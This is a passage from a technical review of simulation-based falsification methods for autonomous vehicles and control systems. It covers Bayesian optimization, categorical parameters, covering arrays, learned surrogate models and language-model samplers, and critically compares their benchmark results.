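Using longer length scales means assuming that each parameter has a modest effect. When one parameter moves across its full range, the correlation between the scores at the two ends is 0.14 with a length scale of 0.5 and 0.74 with a length scale of 1.29. The data can still shorten the length scale of a parameter that turns out to be important, since the prior is broad.

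Hvarfner and colleagues tested the plain method on five tasks, such as tuning a classifier or controlling a simulated humanoid robot, with 124 to 6,392 parameters. It came first on three. SAASBO won another, and the fifth went to a method that happened to start near the centre of the space, where the good solutions were.

*Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi, 2025) gives a numerical reason why Bayesian optimization can fail with many parameters. Software usually fits the surrogate's length scales by following the gradient of the likelihood from a starting value, which is about 0.69 in one common library. In high dimensions this gradient can be so close to zero that 500 steps change the length scale by at most 0.00006. The length scale then stays near its arbitrary starting value regardless of the simulation results. Starting from longer length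 scales fixed this without any special prior. On problems with around 1,000 parameters, though, the paper attributes good results to searching near the best points found so far, not to an accurate surrogate. Long length scales also can't fit a function that varies quickly.

*BO-Arena* (Doumont, Christie and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on six problems with 60 to 6,392 parameters, mostly with 1,000 evaluations per search and 20 repeats. Adding trust regions to the plain method with scaled length scales brought no improvement. This seems to conflict with the transmission results, but Ramezani and colleagues don't mention the scaled prior, so their standard method may have been a weak baseline. Doumont and colleagues also found that several recent papers compared new methods with outdated or faulty versions of the plain one.

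However, it would be a mistake to assume the ranking holds for falsification without testing it. None of the six problems involves finding a violation of a temporal-logic requirement, and a different method won by a wide margin on each of three synthetic functions. Robustness also has flat stretches and jumps, and a surrogate with long length scales would assign even less probability to a narrow band of failures for orange cars between two safe colours. Repeating the 40-parameter transmission searches with the scaled prior would be an easy way to test this.

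### Why a cloud type is not a number

If a tester numbers TaxiNet's six cloud types from 0 to 5 and gives the numbers to a Gaussian process, the kernel treats types 1 and 2 as similar and types 0 and 5 as very different, although the order is arbitrary. Suppose types 1 and 3 have both scored 6 under otherwise identical conditions. With a length scale of two steps, $\sigma_f = 3$ and a prior mean of 4, the surrogate predicts 6.2 for type 2 with a standard deviation of 0.52, so a violation would be almost 12 standard deviations away. If the types are unrelated, the prediction should still be 4 with a standard deviation of 3, which leaves a 9% chance of violation.

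Sorting the cloud types from harmless to dangerous wouldn't solve this, because the order can change with the time of day. Fremont and colleagues found that TaxiNet did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky at 8 a.m., but the reverse was true at 2 p.m.

A kernel for categories checks only whether two values are equal. CoCaBO, a method from 2020, combines such a kernel with an ordinary one for the numerical parameters:

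$$k = (1-\lambda)\,(k_{\text{cat}} + k_{\text{num}}) + \lambda\, k_{\text{cat}}\, k_{\text{num}},$$

where $k_{\text{cat}}$ is the share of categorical parameters on which two scenarios agree. With one category and $\lambda = 0$, changing the clouds shifts robustness by the same amount at every hour, which can't represent the reversal. With $\lambda = 1$, the method fits six unrelated curves, and a budget of 180 simulations leaves 30 for each. A value in between lets the cloud types share some of what the search has learned. At $\lambda = 0.5$, two scenarios that differ only in their clouds have a correlation of 1/3.

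The surrogate also needs a way to propose categories, because there is no gradient from "overcast" to "stratus". CoCaBO runs one multi-armed bandit per categorical parameter and then optimises the numerical parameters for the chosen values. Separate bandits credit single values rather than combinations, which is also a weakness of VerifAI's bandit sampler. Casmopolitan (2021) uses a trust region instead. It limits how many categories can differ from the best scenario so far, and tries changing them one at a time. The search can get stuck if a failure needs two changes and neither lowers robustness alone.

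Decision trees are another kind of surrogate. A tree can split first on whether the sky is clear and then on whether it is past noon, so it doesn't need a distance between cloud types, and it can represent a sudden jump in robustness. A random forest averages many trees and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. But each tree predicts a constant within each region it creates, so it gives little indication of the direction in which robustness falls.

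Published rankings of methods for categorical problems are somewhat suspect. Papenmeier and colleagues point out that two well-known methods, BODi and COMBO, performed well partly because of special structure in the benchmarks.

### Categories in VerifAI

VerifAI's source code marks categories as non-numerical and sets the distance between two of them to 0 if they are equal and 1 otherwise. It can map a numerical range to the interval from 0 to 1, but it maps a category only to a whole number. A sampler that works in the unit cube, such as Halton, therefore can't sample categories directly. The code has functions that split a parameter space in two and rejoin the results, so that one sampler can handle the numerical parameters and another the categories.

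The tester has to declare a categorical parameter as categorical. An example in VerifAI's documentation gives the weather as a whole number from 0 to 12, and the toolkit treats such a range as numerical, so weather 0 is twelve times as far from weather 12 as from weather 1. Scenic also converts a list of options to whole numbers when it passes the choice to VerifAI. This is harmless with the cross-entropy sampler, which ignores the order of the numbers, but a surrogate that measured distances between them would wrongly treat the options as ordered.

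### Covering arrays

With many categories, testers can't try every combination, but they can often try every pair. A covering array of strength $t$ is a set of tests in which every combination of values of any $t$ parameters occurs at least once. Software testers have long used such arrays, based on evidence that combinations of two to four inputs account for more than 90% of software failures. It is less certain whether neural network failures also depend on so few inputs.

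*Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018) applies the idea to a simulated car that relies on a camera and the SqueezeDet detector. The car drives between parked vehicles while a pedestrian steps out, crosses in front of it and turns back. The scenario has 13 discrete parameters: the colours and models of five vehicles, the colours of the pedestrian's shirt and trousers, and whether there is fog. It also has three continuous parameters: the car's starting position, the position of one other vehicle and the pedestrian's speed.

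Dividing each continuous range into four values gives 31.25 billion combinations. A covering array of strength 2 includes all 2,562 pairs of values in 47 tests, whereas 47 random tests would miss about 310 of the pairs. The array guarantees much less for combinations of three or more values. For example, three parameters with five values each have 125 combinations, and 47 tests can include at most 47 of them.

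The search then has two stages:

1. Simulate the 47 tests and rank them by how close their robustness is to zero.
2. Keep the discrete values of the best test and vary the three continuous parameters by simulated annealing. After 50 simulations, move on to the next-best test.

In one of the 47 tests, the detector missed a white car ahead, but the vehicle steered round it. Starting from that test, simulated annealing kept the colours and vehicle models fixed, changed the positions and the pedestrian's speed, and found a rear-end collision.

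Tuncali and colleagues compared this method with uniform sampling over all 16 parameters and with a version that uses random points instead of annealing in the second stage. They ran 20 searches with each method, with 200 simulations per search. The covering array with annealing came closest to zero robustness on average, followed by the covering array with random points and then by uniform sampling.

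The team set the target at zero because it wanted "glancing" cases, in which the car barely hits or barely misses something. Ordinary collisions were easy to find in this scenario, so the experiment doesn't show that covering arrays find a first counterexample sooner. It also doesn't show how much the array itself contributed. Both two-stage methods concentrated on discrete values that had already come close to the target, and 47 random tests might have found such values nearly as well. The 153 simulations left after the first stage were enough to examine only three combinations of discrete values thoroughly.

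*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) continues this work with a larger array of 195 tests. The array has mixed strength, which means the tester can require it to cover all three-way combinations of values for some parameters and only pairwise combinations for others. For each requirement, the search starts from the safe test with the lowest robustness and runs up to 300 more simulations to find as many violations as possible.

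### Constraints and parameters that may not exist

Some combinations make no sense, such as heavy rain from a clear sky. Scenic rejects such scenes and draws again, which becomes slow when there are many constraints. If ten cars each have an independent 50% chance of landing in an allowed position, one draw in 1,024 succeeds on average, and about 14% of attempts to create a scene would fail after using all 2,000 draws that VerifAI allows by default.

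Often the tester can choose parameters that satisfy the constraint from the start. Suppose two cars stand on a 100-metre stretch of road and the second must be at least 10 metres ahead of the first. If the tester draws both positions independently, about 60% of the draws violate the constraint and must be discarded. Drawing the first position and then a gap that fits avoids this, though it makes some arrangements more frequent than before. Fremont and colleagues did something similar for TaxiNet. Their program first chooses whether it rains, with probability 1/3, and if it does, picks only from the cloud types that allow rain.

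The constraints have to be applied while the covering array is being built, because deleting an impossible test afterwards can also remove the only test that contained some possible pair of values.

Conditional parameters cause a different problem. A second car's speed, for example, exists only if there is a second car. VerifAI lets a scenario contain a variable number of cars, such as 1 to 10, and can encode every scenario at the same length by adding empty placeholders for the missing cars. With four numbers per car, a scene with one car has 36 placeholders. A Gaussian process needs a number in each. If the sampler fills them with arbitrary speeds and positions, the Gaussian process can treat two identical simulations as far apart, and the search may waste simulations varying the speed of a car that isn't there. A fixed filler value avoids this, but the Gaussian process then treats an absent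 car as similar to a real one with the same values.

The documentation of Optuna, a Python library for optimisation, describes a cruder solution. Its Gaussian-process sampler passes conditional parameters to a separate sampler, which by default picks their values at random, so the search gets no guidance on them. Tree-based surrogates handle such parameters better, because a tree can branch on whether the second car exists before it branches on that car's speed.

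A tester can also run a separate search for each number of cars, but this takes many simulations. With four parameters per car, the ten searches have 220 parameters in total. At two to five initial simulations per parameter, they would need 440 to 1,100 simulations before the tester could use surrogates to choose further ones.

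## What do learned models of the system and language models add?

The samplers described so far reduce each simulation to a score, or to one score per part of the requirement. They ignore the thousands of speeds and positions in the simulated trajectory, as well as the parameter names, although an engineer could infer something about most parameters' effects from their names. Some tools use the trajectories to learn how the system behaves, and others give the parameter names and the requirement to a language model.

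### Searching a cheap copy of the system

Menghi, Nejati and colleagues (2019), in *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models*, present ARIsTEO, a MATLAB tool for very slow simulators. Their main example is a satellite model that takes about 84 minutes to simulate 24 hours of flight. A Gaussian process would predict the robustness of a run, whereas ARIsTEO's surrogate predicts the trajectory itself:

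1. Simulate one scenario and fit the surrogate to its inputs and outputs.
2. Search the surrogate with S-TaLiRo, which can take hundreds of runs because each one is cheap.
3. Simulate the resulting scenario on the real model. If it violates the requirement, stop.
4. Otherwise the surrogate gave a false alarm. Add the new run to the data, refit the surrogate and return to step 2.

In the yearly competition, the surrogate is an ARX model, which predicts the next output $y_t$ from earlier outputs and inputs:

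$$y_t = a_1 y_{t-1} + a_2 y_{t-2} + b_1 u_{t-k} + b_2 u_{t-k-1} + e_t,$$

where $k$ is a delay and $e_t$ is noise. Suppose a simpler version for a car's speed, with one step per second, is $v_{t+1} = 0.9\,v_t + 0.14\,u_t$. With full throttle ($u = 100$) from rest, it predicts a speed of 123 after 20 seconds, which would break a limit of 120. If the real simulator gives 117, this is a false alarm. Refitting might lower 0.14 to 0.133, and the prediction would then be 116.8.

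A single satellite run gives a learned model of the system about 2.8 million time steps to train on, while a surrogate for robustness would get one number. But all those time steps come from one scenario, so they can't show how the satellite behaves at temperatures that didn't occur in the run.

On five faster models, ARIsTEO's falsification rate was 24 percentage points higher than S-TaLiRo's on average. Most of this difference came from an automatic transmission model, where ARIsTEO's rate was about 95% and S-TaLiRo's was about 8%. On two home-heating models, neither tool's rate exceeded 13%. Menghi and colleagues had chosen the surrogate's structure from 35 candidates by testing them on the same five models, which favours ARIsTEO.

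On the satellite, ARIsTEO found violations of three requirements in about four hours each, while S-TaLiRo found none in four hours. Each simulation takes 84 minutes, so S-TaLiRo could run only about three in that time and had almost no scores to learn from.

### Solving for the worst trajectory

An ARX model is linear, so it fits many systems badly. FReaK, the tool that Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification using Reachability of Surrogate Koopman Models*, introduced, also uses linear equations but applies them to a larger set of variables. Suppose $x$ becomes $0.9x$ at each step and $y$ becomes $0.5y + x^2$. The square makes this system nonlinear. With a third variable $z = x^2$, the rules are

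$$x \to 0.9x, \qquad z \to 0.81z, \qquad y \to 0.5y + z,$$

and all three are linear. This is the idea behind Koopman models. Few real systems become exactly linear with a handful of extra variables, so FReaK fits an approximation. According to Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*, it uses at most 20 functions of the system's state, drawn from a random family.

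Because the surrogate is linear, FReaK can compute its reachable set, which contains every state the surrogate can reach with the allowed inputs. FReaK then finds the trajectory with the lowest robustness in this set by solving a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. These variables can represent choices, such as the time step at which a car exceeds a speed limit. The car only has to exceed the limit once, and a yes-or-no variable for each time step can select when.

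FReaK runs the resulting input on the real simulator. If the system meets the requirement, FReaK adds the run to its data and refits the surrogate, which corrects the surrogate in the scenario where it had predicted the worst outcome. On 16 of the 19 benchmarks from the 2022 competition, FReaK needed fewer simulations than every participating tool.

Solving the program can take exponentially longer as the number of yes-or-no variables grows. *Fast Koopman Surrogate Falsification Using Linear Relaxations and Weights* (Bak, Hekal and colleagues, 2025) replaced robustness with a weighted version that needs no such variables, and reduced computing time and the number of simulations. In the 2025 competition, FReaK also kept the program small by using long time steps. A 100-second run with ten control points had 10-second steps, so the surrogate could miss a near-collision that lasted two seconds.

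*Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) uses a neural network to learn how fast the system's state changes, instead of relying on existing tools, which it says either don't model the full nonlinear behaviour or provide no gradient for the search to follow.

### A decision tree that marks out a region

*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) presents FlexiFal, a tool that offers two kinds of surrogate. One is a neural network that predicts the system's state at any time in a run. FlexiFal searches this network for failures using attack algorithms developed to fool neural networks. Training takes a lot of data and time; for the automatic transmission, it took 10 million rows and four hours. When a simulation shows that a predicted failure is a false alarm, FlexiFal excludes that input and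 searches again without retraining the network. The search can still return nearby inputs, where the network's prediction is probably wrong too.

The other surrogate is a decision tree that predicts robustness directly from the parameters. FlexiFal simulates random scenarios, fits the tree and looks for a leaf with a predicted robustness below zero. If there is none, it takes the leaf whose prediction is closest to zero. The conditions on the path to that leaf define a box in the parameter space, such as "phi > 7.525 and psi > 5.38" in one of the paper's examples. FlexiFal then simulates random scenarios inside the box, and refits the tree if it needs more counterexamples. It counts only failures in the real simulator, so a false alarm wastes simulations but never enters the results.

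Such a box gives an engineer a first description of the dangerous region, though it may be based on very little data. Kundu and colleagues use the default settings of scikit-learn, a Python library, which split the tree until every leaf contains only runs with the same score. Usually that is a single run, so if no run has failed yet, the box is the neighbourhood of the run that has come closest to failing. If all the initial runs have the same score, as can happen with gear requirements, the tree has only one leaf and FlexiFal samples the whole space uniformly.

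A tester has to refit the tree for every new requirement because it predicts robustness. The surrogates in ARIsTEO and FReaK predict trajectories, so the tester can reuse them for another requirement on the same system.

### Learning which input to apply next

CRLFal builds an input signal during the run by reinforcement learning. As Khandait and colleagues describe, one neural network, the actor $\pi$, reads the current state $y_t$ and chooses the next input $u_t$. The simulator advances by one segment, and a monitor computes the reward $r_t$ for that segment's contribution to a violation. A second network, the critic $Q$, learns to predict the total future reward. In the standard form of this algorithm, its training target is

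$$Q(y_t, u_t) \approx r_t + \gamma\, Q\bigl(y_{t+1}, \pi(y_{t+1})\bigr),$$

with $\gamma = 0.99$ in the competition. The actor learns to choose inputs that the critic rates highly. There are no false alarms to remove, because every run uses the real simulator.

Like tree search, this suits violations that take several stages and offers little for parameters that the tester sets once before the run.

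The networks also have little data at first. In the competition's chasing-cars benchmark, where a driver controls the first of five cars, each run has 20 input segments. CRLFal needed only about five simulations on average to find a violation of one of the benchmark's requirements. Its actor has over 40,000 weights but would have had only around 100 steps of experience by then, so training probably contributed little to these early successes.

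### Which simulations count

Comparing these tools by sample efficiency is fair only if the count includes the simulations used to fit their models. On another chasing-cars requirement, FlexiFal's average and median were both exactly 280 simulations, which suggests that these figures include its initial data set. But its developers chose the size of that data set by trial and error for the competition, and the figures leave out the simulations used in those trials.

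FReaK's simulation count is less clear. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues point out that it needs one random simulation before it can build a surrogate. Yet Khandait and colleagues give its 2025 average on the F-16 benchmark as exactly 1.0 simulations over ten searches. ConBO-LS, which starts with 100 sampled scenarios, had a median of 125 on the same benchmark, so at least half of its searches found no violation in the first 100. A random first run is very unlikely to have found a violation in all ten FReaK searches, so either the count leaves out the initial run or that run wasn't random. Counting one more simulation would double FReaK's average, though it would make little difference to a search that takes 100.

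### A language model as the sampler

LLM-Falsifier, a tool by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, prompts a language model for one scenario at a time. It simulates the scenario, computes the robustness and includes the ten most recent results in the next prompt. The method resembles OPRO, an earlier way of using language models as optimisers, but OPRO requests several candidates at each step and includes only the best results so far in the prompt.

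The full prompt contains the requirement as a formula, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the output values at the times of the control points. It also gives the critical time, the moment that determined the robustness. If the operators are nested, the tool follows them down to the innermost statement. For the near miss on the requirement to keep speed below 120, the prompt includes the fact that the robustness of 0.419 comes from a speed of 119.6 at 20 seconds.

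With a smaller open model, the tool found a counterexample to this requirement on its first attempt. The model's stated reasoning included "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed."

The main experiment used gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, with high reasoning effort. It covered 21 competition requirements, with ten searches for each. To limit costs, each search had 100 simulations, while the competing tools had 1,500. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues ranked the tools by falsification rate and then by the average number of simulations in successful searches. LLM-Falsifier came first on 14 requirements, including two ties. On six, it found a counterexample with its first simulation in every search. These are some of the results, with successful searches out of ten and, in brackets, the average number of simulations:

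| Requirement | LLM-Falsifier | Best 2025 tool (FReaK) | Uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission: speed below 120 | 10 (1.0) | 10 (4.8) | 0 |
| Transmission: low engine speed keeps speed below 50 for 8 seconds | 10 (4.7) | 10 (6.2) | 10 (251.3) |
| Five cars: all gaps stay above 7.5 | 10 (9.0) | 10 (110.5) | 7 (338.1) |
| Five cars: nested rule on the last gap | 5 (58.6) | 10 (176.7) | 0 |
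| Transmission: stay in first gear after shifting | 0 | 10 (8.7) | 1 (923.0) |
| Transmission: stay in fourth gear after shifting | 0 | 10 (2.4) | 3 (932.0) |
| Neural magnet controller: settle near the target | 1 (97.0) | 10 (2.0) | 10 (38.6) |
| Same, with a wider tolerance | 0 | 10 (30.9) | 0 |
| Steam condenser with a neural controller | 0 | 10 (45.1) | 0 |

The smaller budget may explain some of the failed searches on the nested rule, where FReaK needed 177 simulations on average, but it doesn't explain the first magnet result. Uniform sampling that needs 38.6 simulations on average would succeed in about 93% of searches limited to 100, while LLM-Falsifier succeeded in 10%.

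Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues attribute LLM-Falsifier's difficulty with the gear requirements to flat scores. LLM-Falsifier did solve the versions for second and third gear, but uniform sampling also solves those quickly.

### Which information helps

To find out which parts of the prompt matter, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested four versions with a smaller model, gpt-5-nano, at low reasoning effort. The plainest version listed numbered inputs with their ranges and past scores, without names or a formula. The others added the formula and names, then the output values, and finally the critical time:

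| Requirement | Scores only | + formula and names | + output values | + critical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed below 120 | 9 (25.2) | 10 (1.4) | 10 (1.4) | 10 (1.2) |
| Low engine speed keeps speed below 50 | 5 (60.2) | 9 (50.7) | 10 (14.2) | 10 (9.3) |
| Five cars: nested rule on the last gap | 0 | 3 (32.0) | 3 (50.0) | 0 |
| Five cars: nested rule on two gaps | 10 (12.0) | 5 (59.0) | 4 (49.5) | 7 (29.0) |
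| Magnet controller: three conditions on position | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) |

Names and the formula were enough for the simple speed limit. The output values helped most with the engine-speed requirement, which combines two conflicting conditions, a slow engine and a fast car. The plain prompt worked best for the nested rule on two gaps, so more information can also hurt. The experiment doesn't show whether gpt-5-mini would benefit from the same additions.

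The last row casts doubt on one of the six instant successes. The plain prompt contained no information about the magnet or the requirement, yet the model's first proposal violated the requirement every time. Uniform sampling found no counterexample to this requirement. The model may have proposed a constant signal, with the same value at every control point, which random sampling almost never produces. If so, a few constant signals would be a fairer baseline than uniform sampling.

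### Asking for several scenarios at once

GLLMPro, new to the 2026 competition, uses GPT-5 with low reasoning effort and requests up to eight scenarios per prompt. Each prompt contains the requirement, the system's inputs and outputs with their original names, and the robustness of earlier tests. Khandait and colleagues describe a filter that then discards any proposal that is malformed, breaks the input limits or repeats an earlier test. The rest go to the simulator, and only those count towards the budget.

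Asking for eight scenarios at once reduces calls to the language model, but the model chooses all eight before getting any results. The filter compares values to 14 digits, so it removes exact repeats but not scenarios that differ only trivially. GLLMPro also prompts the model to name the earlier test each proposal builds on and give a short reason. After the search, a tester can use these links to see whether the model mostly refined earlier tests or tried new regions.

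GLLMPro falsified the two gear requirements that LLM-Falsifier failed to falsify, but in a version of the benchmark with step-shaped inputs, which makes these requirements easier to falsify. It still needed more simulations than uniform sampling on both.

### Would this work on a new system?

The transmission benchmark has been public for about a decade, and the competition's online archive contains its models and validation results. The 2025 report also includes ATheNA's hand-written scores, which indicate what a promising input looks like for each requirement. A language model may have learned some of this in training. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues don't discuss this possibility in their limitations section.

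There is some evidence against simple recall. LLM-Falsifier never solved the first-gear requirement, although a counterexample can almost be read off ATheNA's score, and knowing that full throttle makes a car go fast doesn't require remembering a benchmark. A better test would use an unpublished simulator, or at least change the limits and the signal names.

Physical intuition may also be of little use for finding the failures that matter most in learned systems. A language model can easily guess from the names "throttle" and "speed" how to violate a speed requirement. In the traffic-cone scene, though, it might try fog and darkness long before the colour of a parked car. The names of TaxiNet's cloud types also give no hint that which type is more dangerous depends on the time of day.

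Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues acknowledge that their method does worse when names give little information about cause and effect. Their results support this. Of the 21 requirements, four involve neural controllers, and LLM-Falsifier reliably solved only one of those four, on which the plain prompt did just as well. Stronger models may do better. In searches on the gaps between five cars, gpt-5-mini succeeded in all ten and gpt-5-nano in one, though gpt-5-mini also used a higher reasoning effort.

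Learned models of the system have a similar weakness, because they can't predict a failure if the runs they were fitted to contain no sign of it. The competition's neural controllers take numerical signals as input, so success there is weak evidence that a method can find failures that begin in a camera image.

Language models already write many test scenarios for automated driving. According to Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, this work typically uses high-level descriptions and a pass/fail result, without a robustness score to guide the next attempt. They suggest using a language model to explore and a numerical optimiser to refine what it finds. In a driving simulator, the language model could propose a few unusual combinations of weather, colours and road users, and Bayesian optimization could then vary the distances and speeds.

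Whether LLM-Falsifier is faster than uniform sampling depends on how long each simulation takes. With gpt-5-mini, one iteration on the transmission took about 82 seconds, so the 4.7 iterations for the engine-speed requirement in the first table take over six minutes. If a simulation takes a tenth of a second, uniform sampling finishes its 251 runs in 25 seconds. If a simulation takes a minute, LLM-Falsifier needs about 11 minutes in total and uniform sampling more than four hours. The whole evaluation with gpt-5-mini cost around $100.

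## Which samplers find violations fastest in driving and aircraft simulators?

In several well-known experiments, failures were so common that no sampler could have found the first one much sooner than uniform sampling did. Feedback has helped most where failures are very rare, as in highway traffic and aircraft collision avoidance, but the main experiments on those two systems date from 2018. Newer studies mostly compare whole tools, which differ in much more than their samplers.

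### Systems that fail often

In over 4,000 random runs by Fremont and colleagues, TaxiNet met the relaxed requirement only 55.2% of the time, and in 9.1% of runs the plane left the runway altogether. A perfect sampler could save at most $1/p - 1$ simulations on average. The table sets TaxiNet beside the pole-balancing network that Dreossi and colleagues tested and two systems described further on:

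| System and failure | Share of random runs that failed | Expected wait | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet misses the requirement | 44.8% | 2.2 runs | 1.2 runs |
| TaxiNet leaves the runway | 9.1% | 11 runs | 10 runs |
| Drone passes within 1.5 m of an obstacle | 9.8% | 10 runs | 9 runs |
| Network fails to balance a pole | 3.8% | 26 runs | 25 runs |
| Car on a highway comes very close to a collision | 0.0012% | 81,000 runs | 81,000 runs |

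For TaxiNet's requirement, the best possible sampler would have saved about 36 seconds of simulated taxiing. In the traffic-cone example, Dreossi and colleagues say that active samplers found failures efficiently, but they don't report the number of simulations or a passive sampler's results for comparison.

A better sampler can save more simulation runs as engineers repair a system, because failures become rarer. After one round of retraining, TaxiNet left the runway in only 0.6% of runs, so uniform sampling would need about 167 runs on average to find one such failure.

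### What the TaxiNet team used its samplers for

Since failures were easy to find, Fremont and colleagues spent most of their effort explaining them. In the random runs, TaxiNet did badly between 2 and 3 p.m. under a clear sky, although the runway was bright and easy to see. The plane's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon, and the team suspected that it caused the failures.

To check whether shadows affected performance, the researchers fixed the plane's position, removed the clouds and varied only the time of day, using Halton points to spread a small number of tests evenly. They ran the experiment once as usual and once with shadows switched off in X-Plane. Performance fluctuated strongly in the afternoon in the normal runs, and the fluctuations disappeared without shadows. This comparison is convincing because only the shadows changed. With a single parameter to vary, an evenly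 spaced grid would have worked just as well as Halton points.

Plotting the random runs by position also showed that the plane veered off completely around 1,350 to 1,500 metres down the runway, because a crossing runway hides the markings there. When the team replaced the network's estimates with the true position and heading, the plane met the requirement in every counterexample they replayed, so the fault lay with the network, not the steering controller.

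They then trained new networks on images from different samplers:

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton | 83% | 0.6% |
| Random, with extra images from the runway's start and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

With about 4,000 test runs per network, a difference of one percentage point between random and Halton images could easily be chance. The difference between 3.9% and 0.6% is unlikely to be chance, so those two networks probably do differ. But the paper reports only one network per training set, and networks trained on equally good images can still differ, so this is weak evidence that Halton images are better in general.

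Cross-entropy sampling came last. The team ran it for about 1,200 simulations on the network trained with random images. It ended up assigning 79% probability to starting positions between 1,400 and 1,600 metres, 16% to those between 1,200 and 1,400 metres, and 5% to those in the first 200 metres. That network did worst in these ranges. But the network failed in 18% of random runs, so 1,200 uniform simulations would have produced about 216 counterexamples, and a histogram of their starting positions would probably have shown the same ranges.

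The learned distribution also did not help with retraining. In the paper's appendix, the team enlarged the training set by 20% and trained the network for another 20 passes through the data. The network met the requirement in 85% of runs when the added images were generic, 82% when they came from the cross-entropy distribution, and 73% when they came only from around the crossing. This suggests that a sampler that finds failures quickly does not necessarily produce good training data.

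### Seven scenarios in CARLA

Viswanadha and colleagues (2021) made the most direct comparison of VerifAI's samplers. They took seven scenarios from a list of typical pre-crash situations published by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. A car turns left across oncoming traffic in two of them, one car overtakes another in three, and a pedestrian steps onto the road in two. Each search lasted 30 minutes, and each simulation ran for at most 300 time steps, or about 30 seconds. The requirement was that the centre of the car under test always stay at least 5 metres from the centres of the other vehicles.

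With five simulators running in parallel, cross-entropy found the most counterexamples, the bandit sampler slightly fewer, and Halton the fewest. Scatter plots show that the bandit sampler spread its tests more widely than cross-entropy did, though the paper gives no measure of variety.

This ranking is less informative than it looks, because the counts appear only in a bar chart and the paper reports no repeated searches or significance tests. Even if every run were independent, chance alone would often produce a gap as large as 20 versus 25 counterexamples in 100 runs each. Runs in an active search aren't independent, because one lucky early hit raises the yield of everything after it, so the totals vary even more from search to search.

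The experiment also measured how many counterexamples each sampler found, not how soon it found the first. This measure favours VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler, which improves on uniform sampling only after finding its first counterexample.

The 5-metre rule may also have made some failures too easy to find. Two cars side by side in lanes about 3.5 metres wide have their centres about 3.5 metres apart, so an ordinary, safe overtake would count as a violation. This could affect three of the seven scenarios.

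A separate experiment used the intersection with five other cars, where cross-entropy had found no violations. The bandit sampler used one requirement per car, and its score counted partial success. When the requirements were ranked by importance, the search found a scenario that violated four of the five, or all five with parallel simulators. Without a ranking, it found one that violated three, or four with parallel simulators. The score used with cross-entropy had not counted partial success, and this difference probably mattered more than the change of sampler.

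### Running several simulations at once

Parallel simulation produced the clearest gain in the 2021 study. Using five simulators increased the number of simulations in 30 minutes by a factor of 3.9 on average, ranging from 2.73 to 5.04 depending on the scenario. Five simulators alone can't produce a factor above five. The excess probably comes from differences in run length, since runs can end early and the serial and parallel searches didn't simulate the same scenarios.

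Viswanadha and colleagues also report that a confidence interval for the failure probability shrank to between 44% and 61% of its former width, which they compare to doubling the coverage of the search space. This is the same speed-up measured differently, because the width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs. For the first scenario, a 3.96-fold speed-up should give a ratio of $1/\sqrt{3.96}$, or 0.50, and the reported ratio is 0.51.

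A passive sampler benefits fully from running simulators in parallel because it chooses scenarios without waiting for results. An active sampler with five simulators has to choose each scenario while four results are still outstanding, and how much this reduces its effectiveness depends on the method.

The delay in getting results hardly affects VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler, because each result changes the sampling probabilities only slightly. It doesn't affect the elite version at all if the batches divide evenly among the simulators, because that version already draws each batch in advance.

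A bandit can waste more if it counts a visit only when the result arrives, because its scores stay the same in the meantime and all five simulators may receive scenarios from the same buckets. Counting the visit when the run starts avoids this. In the earlier example, one pending visit would lower the rarely tried bucket's score from 1.36 to 1.24, which may be enough for the next simulator to receive a scenario from a different bucket.

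This weakness is worse in Bayesian optimization, because a fixed surrogate and acquisition function would select the same scenario all five times. But the formula for the surrogate's variance doesn't include the measured scores, so the sampler can lower the uncertainty around a pending scenario before its result is known. Thompson sampling doesn't need this correction because it draws a new random function for each choice.

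Simulated annealing is the sampler least suited to running in parallel, because each step starts from the outcome of the previous one. With five simulators, the natural approach is to run five separate searches.

Delays can also bias the early results. If a crash ends a simulation, failed runs finish sooner than safe ones, so the first results to arrive include too large a share of failures.

### Has anyone compared all six samplers?

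No published study appears to have run all six of VerifAI's samplers on the same scenarios with equal budgets. The 2021 experiments left out uniform sampling, simulated annealing and Bayesian optimization. *D4+* (2025) used VerifAI with Scenic and CARLA to search for an attacker's driving manoeuvres that endanger other cars, but studied only Bayesian optimization and cross-entropy.

Computing time may be one reason. A study needs about 93 searches per sampler to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between falsification rates of 50% and 70% at a 5% significance level. Comparing six samplers on a single scenario, with 100 simulations per search, then requires 55,800 simulations. At one minute each, these take 39 days, or about 10 days with the average speed-up from five simulators. That is a lot for an academic group but feasible for a company that develops self-driving cars.

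### Rare events on a highway

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues applied the cross-entropy method to a system that rarely fails. The car under test drove about 2 kilometres of a simulated Californian highway with five other vehicles. Neural networks trained on recordings of real traffic drove the other five. The search varied the vehicles' starting positions, directions and speeds, and 404 weights of the network that controlled the other drivers, about 500 parameters in all.

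A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision ever fell below a small threshold. At a threshold of 0.14 seconds, a car that relied on laser sensors had a dangerous run about once in 81,000 random simulations. After training, the cross-entropy distribution produced 3 to 10 times as many dangerous runs as random traffic, with the largest gains for the rarest events. For a second car, which used a neural network to steer from camera images, it produced up to 18 times as many. The paper summarizes these results as 2 to 20 times as many rare events.

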